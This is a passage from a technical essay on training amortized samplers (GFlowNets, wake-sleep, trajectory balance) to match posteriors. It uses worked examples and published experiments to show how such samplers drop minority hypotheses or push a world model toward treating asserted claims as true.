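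The match with reverse KL can be incomplete in the GFlowNet setting. When the same object can be built in several ways, training may also learn a second distribution, which describes how to take the object apart. The later paper by Whitammer and colleagues shows that the on-policy gradient for this second distribution is not a KL gradient in either direction. A sampler that settles the facts in a fixed order has no such distribution to learn, so its match with reverse KL is complete. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) extends the gradient result beyond discrete objects to general topological spaces, which would cover a hypothesis that includes a continuous quantity such as a dose.

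It is natural to ask whether a different loss could keep the convenience of trajectory balance and behave more like forward KL. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, construct a family of such losses. Write Δ for the log of the sampler's probability minus the log of the target's. Half of Δ² gives the gradient of reverse KL when training is on-policy. Fawkes and Hartford show that each member of a broad class called f-divergences, which includes both directions of KL, has its own function of Δ with the same property. For forward KL the function is

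e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1

For the missing shared error, Δ is −12.1 and this loss is about 180,000, compared with 73 for half the square. The loss is so steep there that a draw made once in a million still contributes 0.18 to the average gradient, exactly as forward KL requires.

But that is an average over millions of draws. Until the sampler draws the shared error, the loss provides no signal about it, and when it does, one update is about 180,000 times as large as a gentle correction would be. Fawkes and Hartford report that on a molecule-building task they needed settings much closer to ordinary trajectory balance for stable training. When tuning language models, where the exponential could reach e²⁰⁰, they multiply Δ by a small constant before applying the loss. This prevents numerical overflow, but every loss in the family is close to half the square of its input when the input is small, so the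 scaling probably gives up some of the coverage that motivated the change.

Reweighted wake-sleep has the same difficulty, even though it is also meant to minimize forward KL. With five draws per update, the chance that one of them is the shared error is about five in a million. When the shared error is drawn, its normalized weight is almost 1, the maximum, so the average pull toward it is about 0.000005 instead of 0.18. Only an impractically large number of draws per update would remove the bias. Using forward KL therefore does not protect a hypothesis that the sampler has to find through its own draws.

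### Drawing hypotheses from elsewhere

In off-policy training, tempering can flatten the sampler's distribution before drawing from it. Suppose the sampler gives nearly all its probability to one hypothesis and 10⁻⁶ to the shared error. Raising both probabilities to the power 1/4 and rescaling makes the shared error appear in about 3% of draws. Each time it appears, the trajectory balance loss compares the sampler's original probability for it, still 10⁻⁶, with the world model's score.

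An unbiased off-policy estimate of the reverse KL gradient multiplies each draw by a correcting weight, which is the sampler's probability for that draw divided by the probability with which it was actually drawn, here 10⁻⁶ / 0.03. These weights restore the on-policy average, in which the pull toward the shared error is tiny, so they almost cancel the effect of finding that hypothesis through exploration. Trajectory balance omits the weights, which changes the average gradient and makes the pull about 30,000 times stronger in this example.

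Whitammer and colleagues also observe that the weights add noise. They propose replacing the usual variational objectives with off-policy trajectory balance when the target has many separate peaks, or modes. Their comparisons with exact posteriors support this, though only for problems small enough to enumerate.

With replay, the training program stores good hypotheses and returns to them, so one lucky draw can contribute to hundreds of updates. If an object can be built in several ways, the program can sample a way of taking a stored object apart and train on those steps in reverse. Replay guards against forgetting, but it cannot recover a hypothesis that was never stored. It also helps less directly when a sampler reads millions of documents, because an explanation stored for one document may be useless for the next. In that case, replay helps only through what the network generalizes from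 the stored explanations.

Another option is to mix in some random draws. If 20% of draws come uniformly from the four combinations of T and S, the shared error appears at least 5% of the time. With 30 yes-or-no variables, the same 20% gives any one combination a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low to help. Mixing in randomness at each choice works better. If a hypothesis needs three unusual choices, each with a 5% chance, it appears about once in 8,000 draws. In one test environment, Whitammer and colleagues instead made the sampler less likely to stop early, so it reached more distant objects. This worked because they knew roughly where the missing modes would be.

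The formal guarantee for off-policy training is weak because it requires only a nonzero chance of trying each hypothesis. A typical neural sampler already meets this condition when it trains on-policy, since its output probabilities are never exactly zero. A probability of 10⁻⁶ satisfies the condition as well as 0.03 does, but a sampler with a limited training budget may never try a hypothesis that unlikely.

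The guarantee also assumes a flexible enough network. Whitammer and colleagues describe the choice of draws as a choice of how much weight each hypothesis gets in the overall loss. These weights affect the optimum unless one sampler can fit every hypothesis at once. When the earlier sampler that draws T and S separately is trained with trajectory balance on uniform draws from the four combinations, its best value of a is 0.68, so it gives "the claim is false" a probability of 0.32. The posterior gives 0.19, and on-policy training gave 0.014. With exploration, the sampler is therefore too doubtful of the claim instead of too confident in it, and a different mix of draws would give a different probability.

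Generalization may reduce the need for exploration. Jain and colleagues give the example of a grid with known modes at three corners, from which a network could guess a fourth at the remaining corner. Similarly, a sampler that has learned from many documents how reports copy one another might propose a shared error for a new pair of reports without having tried it there. But if the shared error is a minority explanation in nearly every training document, and on-policy training drops it in each, the network may generalize from this too and learn never to propose it.

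### What the sleep objective rarely shows the sampler

The sleep objective avoids the search because each generated text comes with the hypothesis that produced it. If the shared error has a posterior probability of 0.18 for some common kind of text, it is the correct answer for 18% of the generated examples of that kind. The sampler can still miss an entire kind of text.

Suppose the second report on compound C contains the same misprinted digit as the first. This strongly suggests copying, and the world model's posterior for a shared error rises to 0.95. But if the world model generates such a pair only once in a million examples, a training run of a million examples will contain about one. The network will probably treat the misprint as noise and output 0.18, as it does for ordinary pairs of reports.

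The forward KL at this text is 1.44 nats, which is a serious error, but it adds only about 0.0000014 to the loss when averaged over everything the world model generates. The sampler can therefore have a nearly perfect sleep loss and still be badly wrong on a text where the evidence of a shared error is unusually clear.

Unlike missing hypotheses in on-policy training, this gap is simple to fix if someone anticipates it. A developer can make the world model generate shared errors more often than its prior implies, then weight each example by its true prior probability divided by its adjusted one. The sampler then sees more of the rare cases, but its target is still the original posterior. Without the weights, it would learn the posterior of a world in which shared errors are common. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that synthetic data can also train an inference network on high-risk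 situations that seldom occur in real data. This requires that the world model can produce those situations and that the developer thinks to request them.

The weakness becomes more serious when the world model is still learning. Le and colleagues show this with 20 clusters of numbers, spaced 10 apart, where the sampler must identify which cluster a number came from. In the real data, each cluster is more common than the one before it. They deliberately started the world model with the opposite pattern, so it hardly ever generated numbers from the later clusters.

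Wake-sleep training with two draws per update ended with a world model that gave no probability to the last ten clusters. Those ten produce about 67% of the data under the frequencies that Le and colleagues set. The sampler matched the faulty model's posterior well. The world model learned from the sampler's guesses and the sampler learned from the world model's output, neither of which ever included those clusters. Le and colleagues call this "branch-pruning." Reweighted wake-sleep on real data lost the last five clusters, and methods based on the evidence lower bound lost the last two.

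Training dropped clusters that held most of the data here, so a poor start is enough to lose a hypothesis even if it is not improbable. When all the clusters started out equally common, the sleep objective did better than reweighted wake-sleep. Drawing 20% of the proposals uniformly prevented the pruning, even with two draws per update. With 20 clusters, this gives each cluster at least a 1% chance per draw, but that minimum would not be available in a model of real documents.

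### Supplying hypotheses that people already have

The 2025 Scientist AI paper relies on the sampler to retain competing explanations. Bengio and colleagues describe two equally good explanations of the data, one of which predicts that an action will cause harm. They want the system to average over both, and they argue that a Bayesian training objective pushes it to cover all the plausible hypotheses and that more computation brings it closer to the optimum. The argument is right about the optimum, but it leaves open how much computation the sampler would need to find a hypothesis it is missing.

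Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty. They compare the possible theories to a landscape in which altitude stands for probability, and training to a visually impaired explorer who has only an altimeter. The explorer learns the height of each spot visited and can guess from familiar terrain where other mountains are, but cannot be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. Checking every theory would take an infeasible amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues compare this to science, whose conclusions hold only until someone thinks of a better theory.

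Their remedy is to give the system all existing human scientific theories as hypotheses, and to evaluate each by its prior probability and its fit to the data. In the example, this means giving the training program the shared-error hypothesis. The program then incurs the squared error of 146 every time it tries that hypothesis, instead of once in a million draws. It can also check the sampler by computing p(z, x) / q(z | x) for a supplied hypothesis. For the shared-error hypothesis, this ratio is about 180,000 times too high.

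Bengio and colleagues claim only that this prevents the system from overlooking a theory that human scientists have already proposed. It cannot reveal a better one. The method is also harder to apply to claims in text, because many of the relevant explanations are too specific to count as theories. For example, the fact that these two reports on compound C share a misprint would not be in any textbook. Historians and fact-checkers do know that sources copy from one another and from a common original, so developers could supply this general pattern as a template to try on every group of documents. The template would help only if the world model had variables for copying and assigned them sensible probabilities.

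Bengio and colleagues treat errors near a known mode separately. When a sampler finds roughly the right theory but gets its details wrong, they suggest estimating the size of its errors and putting confidence intervals around its probabilities. A guardrail, a check that blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high, could then use a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. These intervals may help little when the sampler has missed a mode entirely. If the error estimates come from hypotheses that the sampler itself draws, they will be small, because the loss on those hypotheses is already close to zero.

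## Whether the risk passes entirely to the world model

The risk passes entirely to the world model if training reaches every hypothesis that matters, the sampler is large enough to represent the posterior for any text, and the world model stays fixed throughout. Under these conditions, training doesn't push the sampler to treat whatever a text asserts as true, so any tendency to do so must come from the world model. In practice, the two networks often train together, the sampler has errors of its own, and some algorithms train the world model on the sampler's guesses. Each of these makes the transfer of risk incomplete.

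### The case for a complete transfer

More training or a larger network brings a posterior-trained sampler closer to the world model's answer, which for compound C is 5/6. If developers correct the world model, retraining moves the sampler toward the corrected answer. For example, if they find that 40% of sources are indiscriminate instead of 20%, the correct answer for the same text drops to 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71. The assumption about honesty is in one place, where people can read and dispute it. This advantage is smaller when the world model is itself a large neural network, but developers can still examine such a model directly, for instance by setting a claim to false and counting how often the model generates text that asserts it.

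So the sampler ends up with the world model's assumptions about how reliable its sources are. This is an improvement only if those assumptions are reasonable, and text alone may not be enough to learn reasonable ones.

### Three worlds behind the same text

If a single source asserts 60% of the claims it could make and stays silent on the rest, at least three different worlds could have produced that record. In all of them, the source asserts every true claim, but the worlds differ in how many claims are true and how many false ones the source also asserts.

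| World | Share of claims that are true | Share of false claims the source asserts | Posterior that an asserted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60% | 0% | 1 |
| Mixed | 50% | 20% | 0.83 |
| Unreliable | 20% | 50% | 0.33 |

Each of the three worlds predicts 600 assertions and 400 silences out of 1,000 claims. If the documents contain exactly that, all three worlds have a log-likelihood of −673 nats, and they would still be tied with ten times as many documents. A perfect sampler reproduces whichever world its developers chose. If they chose the reliable world, the sampler gives every asserted claim a probability of 1, which is the assertion-truth shortcut, and its training loss does not reveal the problem.

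The Scientist AI design would average over the three worlds instead of committing to one. With equal prior weights, the average is (1 + 0.83 + 0.33) / 3, or 0.72. This is more cautious than choosing the reliable world, but the text cannot shift the weights, so the 0.72 depends entirely on the prior. Evidence from outside the text would quickly show which world is the real one. If a laboratory tested 100 of the asserted claims, it would find about 100, 83 or 33 of them true, depending on the world.

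Knowing in advance what share of claims are true would help only if we also knew how the source treats true and false claims. Suppose half of all claims are true. A source that asserts every true claim and 20% of false ones asserts 60% of claims overall, as does a source that asserts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The posterior probability that an asserted claim is true is 0.83 for the first source and 0.67 for the second. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, plot a continuous version of this ambiguity, using three models with the same prior and data distribution but very different posteriors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) argues that the ambiguity is general for deep models of this type whenever the prior on the hidden variables does not depend on anything observed.

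A source might also assert 60% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The posterior is then 0.5, the same as the prior, so the text provides no information about the claim. Machine learning researchers call this posterior collapse, and many have blamed it on the sampler or on the way it trains. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the text is equally probable under every value of the hidden variable z. If the likelihood is the same for every z, it cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves the prior; conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the likelihood cannot have varied with z.

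Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. One best-fitting model recovers the two clusters. Another fits the data equally well by making each of its clusters a copy of the whole data set, so the cluster label gives no information about a point. No sampler can fix this second model, because its exact posterior has collapsed. Text models are especially prone to collapse because, as Kim and colleagues explain, a network that predicts each word from the earlier ones may fit the text well without any hidden variable.

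This result supports the view that the risk passes to the world model, since a failure that looks like the sampler's actually comes from that model. But Wang and colleagues also note that an overly restrictive sampler can collapse even when the exact posterior does not.

More sources can break the tie among the three worlds. Suppose a second source behaves like the first but makes its mistakes independently. The two would never disagree in the reliable world, but they would disagree on 16% of claims in the mixed world and 40% in the unreliable one, so a modest number of documents would be enough to distinguish the worlds. If both sources copy their claims from the same handbook, they agree in all three worlds and the tie remains. A reader could reconstruct the handbook almost perfectly from a hundred sources that each introduce a few slips of their own, but still could not tell whether the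 handbook is right.

### When the two networks train together

In joint training the world model changes along with the sampler, and it affects both terms of the evidence lower bound, log p(x) and the sampler's reverse KL. The bound rises when the world model fits the text better, and it also rises when the world model's posterior becomes easier for the sampler to match. Yacoby and colleagues write the resulting loss, apart from a constant, as

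Joint loss = KL(p_data(x) || p(x)) + average of KL(q(z | x) || p(z | x))

In the earlier example with two reports on compound C, a sampler that draws the hidden variables separately cannot get its reverse KL below about 0.197 nats. A second world model could give the same reports the same probability but make a claim true whenever sources assert it. Its posterior for "true" would be 1, which the same sampler can match exactly, so its bound would be about 0.197 nats higher for each text of this kind. The second model would still have the higher bound if it made the reports up to about 18% less probable.

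The advantage accumulates over documents. Suppose a developer compares the two world models by Bayes' rule, starting from equal weights, but uses the bound in place of log p(x). After 20 such pairs of reports, the honest model's weight would fall to about 2%. With exact likelihoods, the weights would stay equal.

The bound can also differ among the three single-source worlds, even though the text fits them equally well. Suppose that sources are again either careful or indiscriminate, and that the sampler draws the type of source and the truth of the claim separately. The reliable world has only careful sources, so the sampler can match its posterior exactly. In the mixed world, a sampler that gives some probability to both "careful" and "false" will sometimes draw a careful source asserting a falsehood. This combination has zero probability under the world model, so the reverse KL is infinite.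 The best such sampler never draws "false", which lowers the bound by log(6/5), or 0.18 nats. The bound falls by the same amount in the unreliable world, where the best sampler instead never draws a careful source and gives the claim a 0.2 probability of being true instead of 0.33. The bound is therefore highest for the reliable world, in which assertion and truth coincide.

A world model can also simplify its posterior without becoming credulous. In the example with two reports, 98% of the posterior lies on two combinations, a true claim from independent sources and a false claim from sources that share an error. The world model could replace its variable for independence with one that indicates whether the case is one of these two. A sampler that draws this variable and the truth of the claim separately would lose only about 0.004 nats and would give "false" a probability of 0.187, close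 to the correct 0.19. Joint training could therefore lead to an honest model with more convenient variables, but the bound does not favor that outcome over a credulous model.

Yacoby and colleagues show the effect in variational autoencoders, in which a neural world model and a neural sampler train together on the evidence lower bound. In a small example with two measured quantities, the model that generated the data had a loss of 0.532. The lowest achievable loss was 0.196, from a model that missed the correlation between the two quantities, the only notable feature of the data. In their experiments with more flexible models, they started half of the training runs at the true parameters, so an unlucky starting point does not explain the failures well.

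A flexible world model may not have to fit the data any worse. Of the three models that share a distribution of data, one has posteriors with several peaks, and another has simpler posteriors that the sampler can match more closely. The bound favors the simpler one even when the other generated the data, and nobody could detect the substitution from the fit. *Towards Model-Agnostic Posterior Approximation for Fast and Accurate Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes the same problem in two data sets, where a variational autoencoder can estimate the distribution of the data accurately but its simple sampler prevents it from recovering the function that produced them.

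Larger models also provide evidence. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) trained some world models alongside a simple sampler, which treats the hidden variables as independent, and others alongside a more flexible one. They then fitted the best simple approximation to each image's posterior separately. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this approximation fell short of log p(x) by 1.4 nats for the world model trained with the simple sampler and by 24.6 nats for the one trained with the flexible sampler. The first world model had evidently developed posteriors that suited its sampler.

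In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect a similar effect in Scientist AI, which may use the inference network itself to estimate how well each theory fits the data. If inference under a theory takes a lot of computation, the network will approximate it badly and underestimate the theory's likelihood, so the theory loses posterior probability. Approximate inference with limited computation therefore favors theories that take less computation to use, even if they are not the best overall.

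They present this as an explanation of how science works. The equations of quantum physics are hard to apply to a large molecule, so a system with limited computation would rely on chemistry, and for still larger systems on biology. Relying on chemistry is justified because it predicts well. But a theory that people simply report what is true also takes little computation to use, while one that includes motives, copying and honest mistakes takes a lot. If both predict the text equally well, as the three worlds do, the mechanism would favor the theory that people report what is true.

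### Errors of the sampler's own

A fixed world model removes that pressure, but the sampler can still miss its posterior. Cremer and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. The approximation gap is the error of the best distribution the sampler's form allows for a given input. The amortization gap is the extra error from using one network for all inputs instead of optimizing for each one. For the simple sampler, they measured these gaps in nats per image:

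| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

The amortization gap was the larger part on the two harder data sets, even though the measurements used images from the training set. A larger network reduced it from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The hidden variables in these models are continuous and unrelated to truth, so the sizes of the gaps probably do not carry over to a world model of text. But a sampler for text would have the same two sources of error.

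Either kind of error could produce some of the shortcut. In the mixed world, the separate sampler assigns "true" a probability of 1 because of the sampler's form.

A network that is too small can have a similar problem under the sleep objective. Suppose half of all claims have a prior of 0.5 and the other half have a prior of 0.01, with 20% of sources indiscriminate as before. After an assertion, the posterior is 0.83 for a plausible claim and 0.05 for an implausible one. A network that cannot tell the two kinds apart learns to respond to the assertion and ignore what the claim says, so it gives the same answer for both. The best single answer is 0.51 / 0.808, or 0.63, which is right on average but far too high for the implausible claims.

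Errors may also grow along a chain of reports. In *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, Turner and Sahani (2011) studied joint training on sequences of observations and, according to Yacoby and colleagues, showed that an inflexible approximation fails to carry uncertainty forward through time. By analogy, if a second report copies the first and a third copies the second, doubt about the first should persist through to the third. A sampler that treats the reports' accuracy as independent could lose that doubt after the first step.

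The sleep objective also leaves the sampler untrained on real documents that are unlike anything the world model generates. If the world model almost never produces satire, the sampler's answer for a satirical article depends on how the sampler generalizes, and it could easily treat the article's claims like any others. Researchers have measured failures of this kind in networks trained on scientific simulators and then given real data.

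In joint training, these errors also affect the world model. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) notes that a large amortization gap moves training further from maximum likelihood. A more flexible sampler is therefore not enough to protect the world model if the shared network still makes large errors.

### Training the world model on the sampler's guesses

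In wake-sleep, the sampler's errors reach the world model more directly, because the wake step treats the sampler's guesses as observed facts. The effect is easy to calculate with a single source.

Let r be the sampler's probability that an asserted claim is true, and suppose it always answers "false" when the source is silent. The source still asserts 60% of claims. In the wake step's training pairs, asserted true claims then have a frequency of 0.6r, asserted false claims 0.6(1 − r), and silences about false claims 0.4. If the step runs to its optimum, the world model takes on these frequencies, and its posterior for an asserted claim becomes

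0.6r / [ 0.6r + 0.6(1 − r) ] = r

The world model's posterior now equals the sampler's probability, r. An r of 1 gives the reliable world, 5/6 gives the mixed world, and 1/3 gives the unreliable world. The sleep step then trains the sampler to match the world model's posterior, which it already does, so the loop stops there.

Suppose the world model starts with the mixed world's correct figures, but the sampler is poorly initialized and gives asserted claims a 0.99 probability of being true. After one full wake step, 59.4% of claims are true in the world model, and the source asserts only 1.5% of false ones. The world model's posterior for asserted claims has risen from 0.83 to 0.99. The sampler's temporary error has become a lasting property of the world model, but the fit to the text has not changed, because the world model still predicts assertions exactly 60% of the time.

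Bornschein and Bengio's weighted draws reduce the damage. With enough draws, the world model trains on its own posterior, which stays at 0.83. With five draws per text, the sampler in this example produces "false" at least once for only about 5% of the texts, and the world model's posterior still rises to about 0.96.

A second, independent source lets the loop correct itself. Suppose two sources behave as in the mixed world, and the sampler initially assigns a probability of 0.99 to a claim that both assert. After one wake step, the world model's posterior is 0.972. If the sampler then learns to match it, further rounds approach the correct value of 0.962. The correction comes from claims on which the sources disagree, since these show how often a source asserts something false. If one source copies the other, they never disagree, and the posterior stays at 0.99.

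### What the remedies leave

The most direct remedy is to freeze the world model before training the sampler. The sampler's errors then cannot affect the world model through either the bound or the wake step, and developers can use more computation on the sampler without changing its target. But freezing also preserves what the world model has already learned, so the model may remain credulous if an earlier stage of training used the evidence lower bound with a simple sampler. If the world model is small enough to enumerate, developers can avoid this by maximizing log p(x) directly, without a sampler. This is not possible for a realistic world model, which would also need updating as new documents arrive. The 2025 design may not allow the world model to be fully separated from the sampler, because it uses the inference network to help weigh the theories.

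A richer sampler can remove the pressure toward simple posteriors. For the two reports, a sampler that draws one variable and then the other can match the posterior exactly, so the credulous model loses its advantage of 0.197 nats. More error remains in larger problems. On the simplified CIFAR-10 photographs, Cremer and colleagues found that a flexible sampler had a smaller approximation gap than the simple one (1.60 versus 14.75 nats) but a larger amortization gap (42.12 versus 37.47 nats).

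More flexibility can also be harmful. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly expressive sampler generalizes poorly, and that limiting its capacity can keep both networks from overfitting the training set. This objection seems weaker for the sleep objective with a frozen world model, because the world model can supply new examples indefinitely. Labeling some of the documents does not necessarily help. Yacoby and colleagues found that richer samplers introduced new problems when some hidden variables had labels. They also describe a "functional collapse" in partly labeled data, in which the model generates the same distribution of observations for every label. With a truth variable, the model would generate text from the same distribution whether a claim is true or false.

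Tightening the bound, as the importance weighted autoencoder does, has a similar but partial effect. In the example with two reports, 20 draws from a separate sampler with the correct marginal probabilities reduce the honest model's disadvantage from 0.197 nats to about 0.02, but that still adds up to about 20 nats over 1,000 such texts. In Yacoby and colleagues' experiments, a version with 20 draws learned the data distribution much better than the standard method, though not perfectly. A tighter bound also gives the sampler a weaker training signal, as Le and colleagues warned.

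Wang and colleagues propose changing the world model instead. They build its likelihood so that different values of a hidden variable always give different distributions of observations, which rules out posterior collapse without a special training objective. This constraint would exclude a world in which the source asserts 60% of claims whether or not they are true, but it would not help to choose among the reliable, mixed and unreliable worlds, because in each the source asserts true claims more often than false ones.

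## Experiments on small models whose correct answers are known

The worked examples so far show that a sampler can drop a hypothesis or mislead its world model, but not how often this happens when real networks train. Measuring that requires a correct answer to compare with, so researchers have tested samplers on world models small or regular enough for a computer to find the posterior exactly, or at least to estimate log p(x) closely. The hidden facts in these tests are such things as cluster labels, the grammar of a sentence and the links in a causal graph. None of the studies has separate variables for whether a claim is true and whether somebody asserted it. Their results show how closely a sampler approaches a posterior, but not whether that posterior is credulous.

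### Handwritten digits

Bornschein and Bengio compared plain wake-sleep with their full reweighted algorithm on black-and-white MNIST digits. The world models had one to three layers of 200 on-off hidden units. One type of sampler chose the units in a layer independently, and a more flexible type let each unit depend on those already chosen. The score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), in nats per image, so lower is better.

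| Hidden layers | Plain wake-sleep | Reweighted, independent sampler | Reweighted, flexible sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.3 | 103.1 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 106.9 | 93.4 | 91.1 |
| 3 | 101.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 |

With independent samplers, the reweighted algorithm gained 11 to 14 nats. Making the sampler flexible added up to 8 more. The world model kept the same form, so the better sampler evidently helped it learn.

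The two algorithms differ in how they train both networks, so Bornschein and Bengio also ran a comparison that varied only the sampler's update. The sleep objective alone gave 93.4 nats, the reweighted update on real images gave 92.8, and using both gave 91.9. Leaving the sampler untrained gave 171.4. Similar estimates in the paper have margins of error of about 0.4 nats, so the difference between the sleep and reweighted updates is barely measurable. Extra draws stopped helping at about 5 per image for flexible samplers and 25 for independent ones.

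Likelihood is only an indirect measure of the sampler, because nobody knows the correct values of the hidden units for a handwritten 7. Bornschein and Bengio estimated p(x) by averaging p(z, x) / q(z | x) over 100,000 of the sampler's draws. If the sampler almost never draws a hypothesis that has 18% of the posterior, this average will usually leave out that 18%, and the estimate of log p(x) will be only 0.2 nats too low, which would be within the margin of error.

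### Ambiguous sentences

Le and colleagues ran a more direct test using a textbook grammar with six words and a probability for each rule. The hidden variable is the parse tree, which records the rules that produced a sentence. "Astronomers saw stars with telescopes" has two trees, one for the sensible reading, in which the astronomers used the telescopes, and one for the odd reading, in which the stars had them. The trees differ in a single rule, which has a probability of 0.3 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The sensible reading is therefore a minority hypothesis, with a posterior probability of 3/7 against 4/7 for the odd one.

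Le and colleagues trained a sampler and a grammar together on sentences from the true grammar. They compared the sleep objective, reweighted wake-sleep and two ways of optimizing the importance weighted bound, with 2 to 20 draws per sentence. To keep the computation equal, they generated one sentence for the sleep objective for each proposal they drew with the other methods. They measured the forward KL from the true posterior to the sampler, up to a constant.

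The sleep objective kept improving with more draws, and it produced the best sampler and the best grammar. Reweighted wake-sleep improved only slightly, and the two methods based on the bound did not improve. All three methods had difficulty because a proposed tree rarely produces the given sentence, so twenty proposals may all be wrong. Le and colleagues had even softened the likelihood to give partial credit for near misses.

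These results have two weaknesses. Many runs got stuck generating enormous trees, and only about six in ten remained for the sleep objective and reweighted wake-sleep after a 100-hour limit. The results are also measured by the sleep loss on the true grammar, which favors a sampler trained with that loss.

In *GFlowNet-EM for learning compositional latent variable models*, Hu, Malkin and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison but measured reverse KL instead. They trained a grammar with a 9,672-word vocabulary on English sentences of up to 20 words, then froze it. A 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion possible tree shapes, but for this type of grammar an algorithm can sum over all of them. The exact negative log-likelihood is 5.65 nats per word. A sampler gives an upper bound on this figure, and the gap between the bound and the exact value is the sampler's reverse KL per word, including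 any error in the order in which it assembles the tree.

| How the sampler trained | Bound, nats per word | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 13.14 | 7.49 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 9.40 | 3.75 |
| Trajectory balance with exploration | 8.95 | 3.30 |
| Subtrajectory balance with exploration | 8.56 | 2.91 |
| Sleep objective alone | 6.03 | 0.38 |
| Subtrajectory balance, exploration and sleep | 5.97 | 0.32 |

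Subtrajectory balance is a version of trajectory balance that also compares partly built trees. Although the sleep objective minimizes forward KL, it reached a much lower reverse KL than the methods that minimize reverse KL. Together with the results from Le and colleagues, this makes a good case for using the sleep objective when the right hypothesis is hard to find and the world model is close to correct. Exploration made little difference here, since its gain of 0.45 nats was smaller than the variation between runs of about 1.4 nats.

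Even the best sampler was far from exact, since 0.32 nats per word adds up to 6.4 nats over a 20-word sentence. The table also can't show whether a sampler kept both readings of an ambiguous sentence, because dropping a reading with 18% of the posterior would add only about 0.01 nats per word.

### Four peaks on a grid

Whitammer and colleagues tested coverage more directly on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The sampler starts in one corner and moves one cell up or to the right at a time until it stops. It should stop at each cell with probability proportional to the cell's score. The scoring formula puts almost all of the probability in four equal regions near the corners and about 0.4% in the cells between them. A sampler that never crosses from the first region to the others misses three quarters of the probability.

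The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. It is zero when the two match and reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, when they don't overlap. Whitammer and colleagues tuned each objective separately and trained with it on a million draws, in five runs.

Reverse KL could reach a low loss without finding all four regions. Forward KL found the regions sooner but reproduced them inaccurately, with an uneven texture where the target is flat. Trajectory balance found all four and came closest to the target. Exploration helped all the methods, but it helped trajectory balance the most.

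In this experiment, "forward KL" means reweighting the sampler's own draws, as reweighted wake-sleep does. The method couldn't use the sleep objective because a grid with scores can't generate training pairs. It found distant regions better than the earlier example with the shared error would suggest, probably because the grid has only 16,384 cells and each update used 64 draws. The probability of reaching a far corner by chance was much higher than one in a million.

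The advantage of on-policy trajectory balance over reverse KL may not hold for claims in text either. It probably comes from training the second distribution, which is for taking objects apart, and a sampler that settles facts in a fixed order has no such distribution.

The ranking also changed on an easier grid. Whitammer and colleagues raised the score of the cells between the regions so that those cells held about a quarter of the probability. Reverse KL then did better than forward KL and matched trajectory balance. Reverse KL's tendency to miss regions did little harm when the sampler could easily move between them.

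The molecule-building task is too large for an exact comparison, so accuracy was measured on held-out molecules by the correlation between the log of the sampler's probability for each molecule and the log of its score. A perfect sampler would have a correlation of 1. Off-policy trajectory balance had the highest correlation, while no setting of off-policy forward KL exceeded 0.1.

### Links in a causal graph

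A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly affect which others. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) introduced DAG-GFlowNet, which samples such graphs from their posterior given a data set D. It starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, never completing a loop, until it samples a stop action. The score of a graph G is p(D | G) p(G).

*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) gives the condition that training enforces when one arrow turns G into G′:

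score(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = score(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

P_B is a fixed distribution over which arrow to remove from G′. Because the sampler could stop at either graph, the condition uses the scores of both and does not involve the total Z. This is a variant of detailed balance, the GFlowNet loss that compares neighboring steps.

These posteriors often have several peaks. For instance, if two variables are correlated, the graphs X → Y and Y → X fit the data equally well under the scoring rule in these tests, so they should get the same probability. There are 25 possible graphs of three variables, 543 of four and about 29,000 of five, so a computer can list them all and calculate the exact posterior.

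Whitammer and colleagues did this for 20 data sets of each size, with 100 observations in each. They report the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior:

| Objective | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance, off-policy | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
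| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

A sampler that kept 40% of the posterior in the right proportions and dropped the rest would score about 0.27, close to the score of on-policy trajectory balance with five variables. Dropping 1% would give at least 0.0035, seven times the off-policy score. The off-policy result is the clearest evidence that off-policy trajectory balance can keep minority hypotheses, at least when there are only 29,000 candidates. The off-policy runs also replayed stored graphs, so the table does not separate the effect of replay from that of exploration.

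The two on-policy rows are nearly equal because P_B is fixed here, which gives both methods the same average gradient. Off-policy reverse KL does worst on the larger graphs because it needs importance weights. Deleu notes that these usually leave the gradient estimates noisy, even with a standard noise-reduction technique.

The probability of a single arrow is the total probability of all the graphs that contain it. Of the quantities in these experiments, it is the closest to the probability that a claim is true, since an arrow is either present or absent just as a claim is either true or false. Whitammer and colleagues compared the arrow probabilities with the exact ones by root-mean-square error and found much the same pattern. Off-policy GFlowNets remained accurate at every graph size, on-policy methods got worse as the graphs grew, and off-policy reverse KL got worse fastest.

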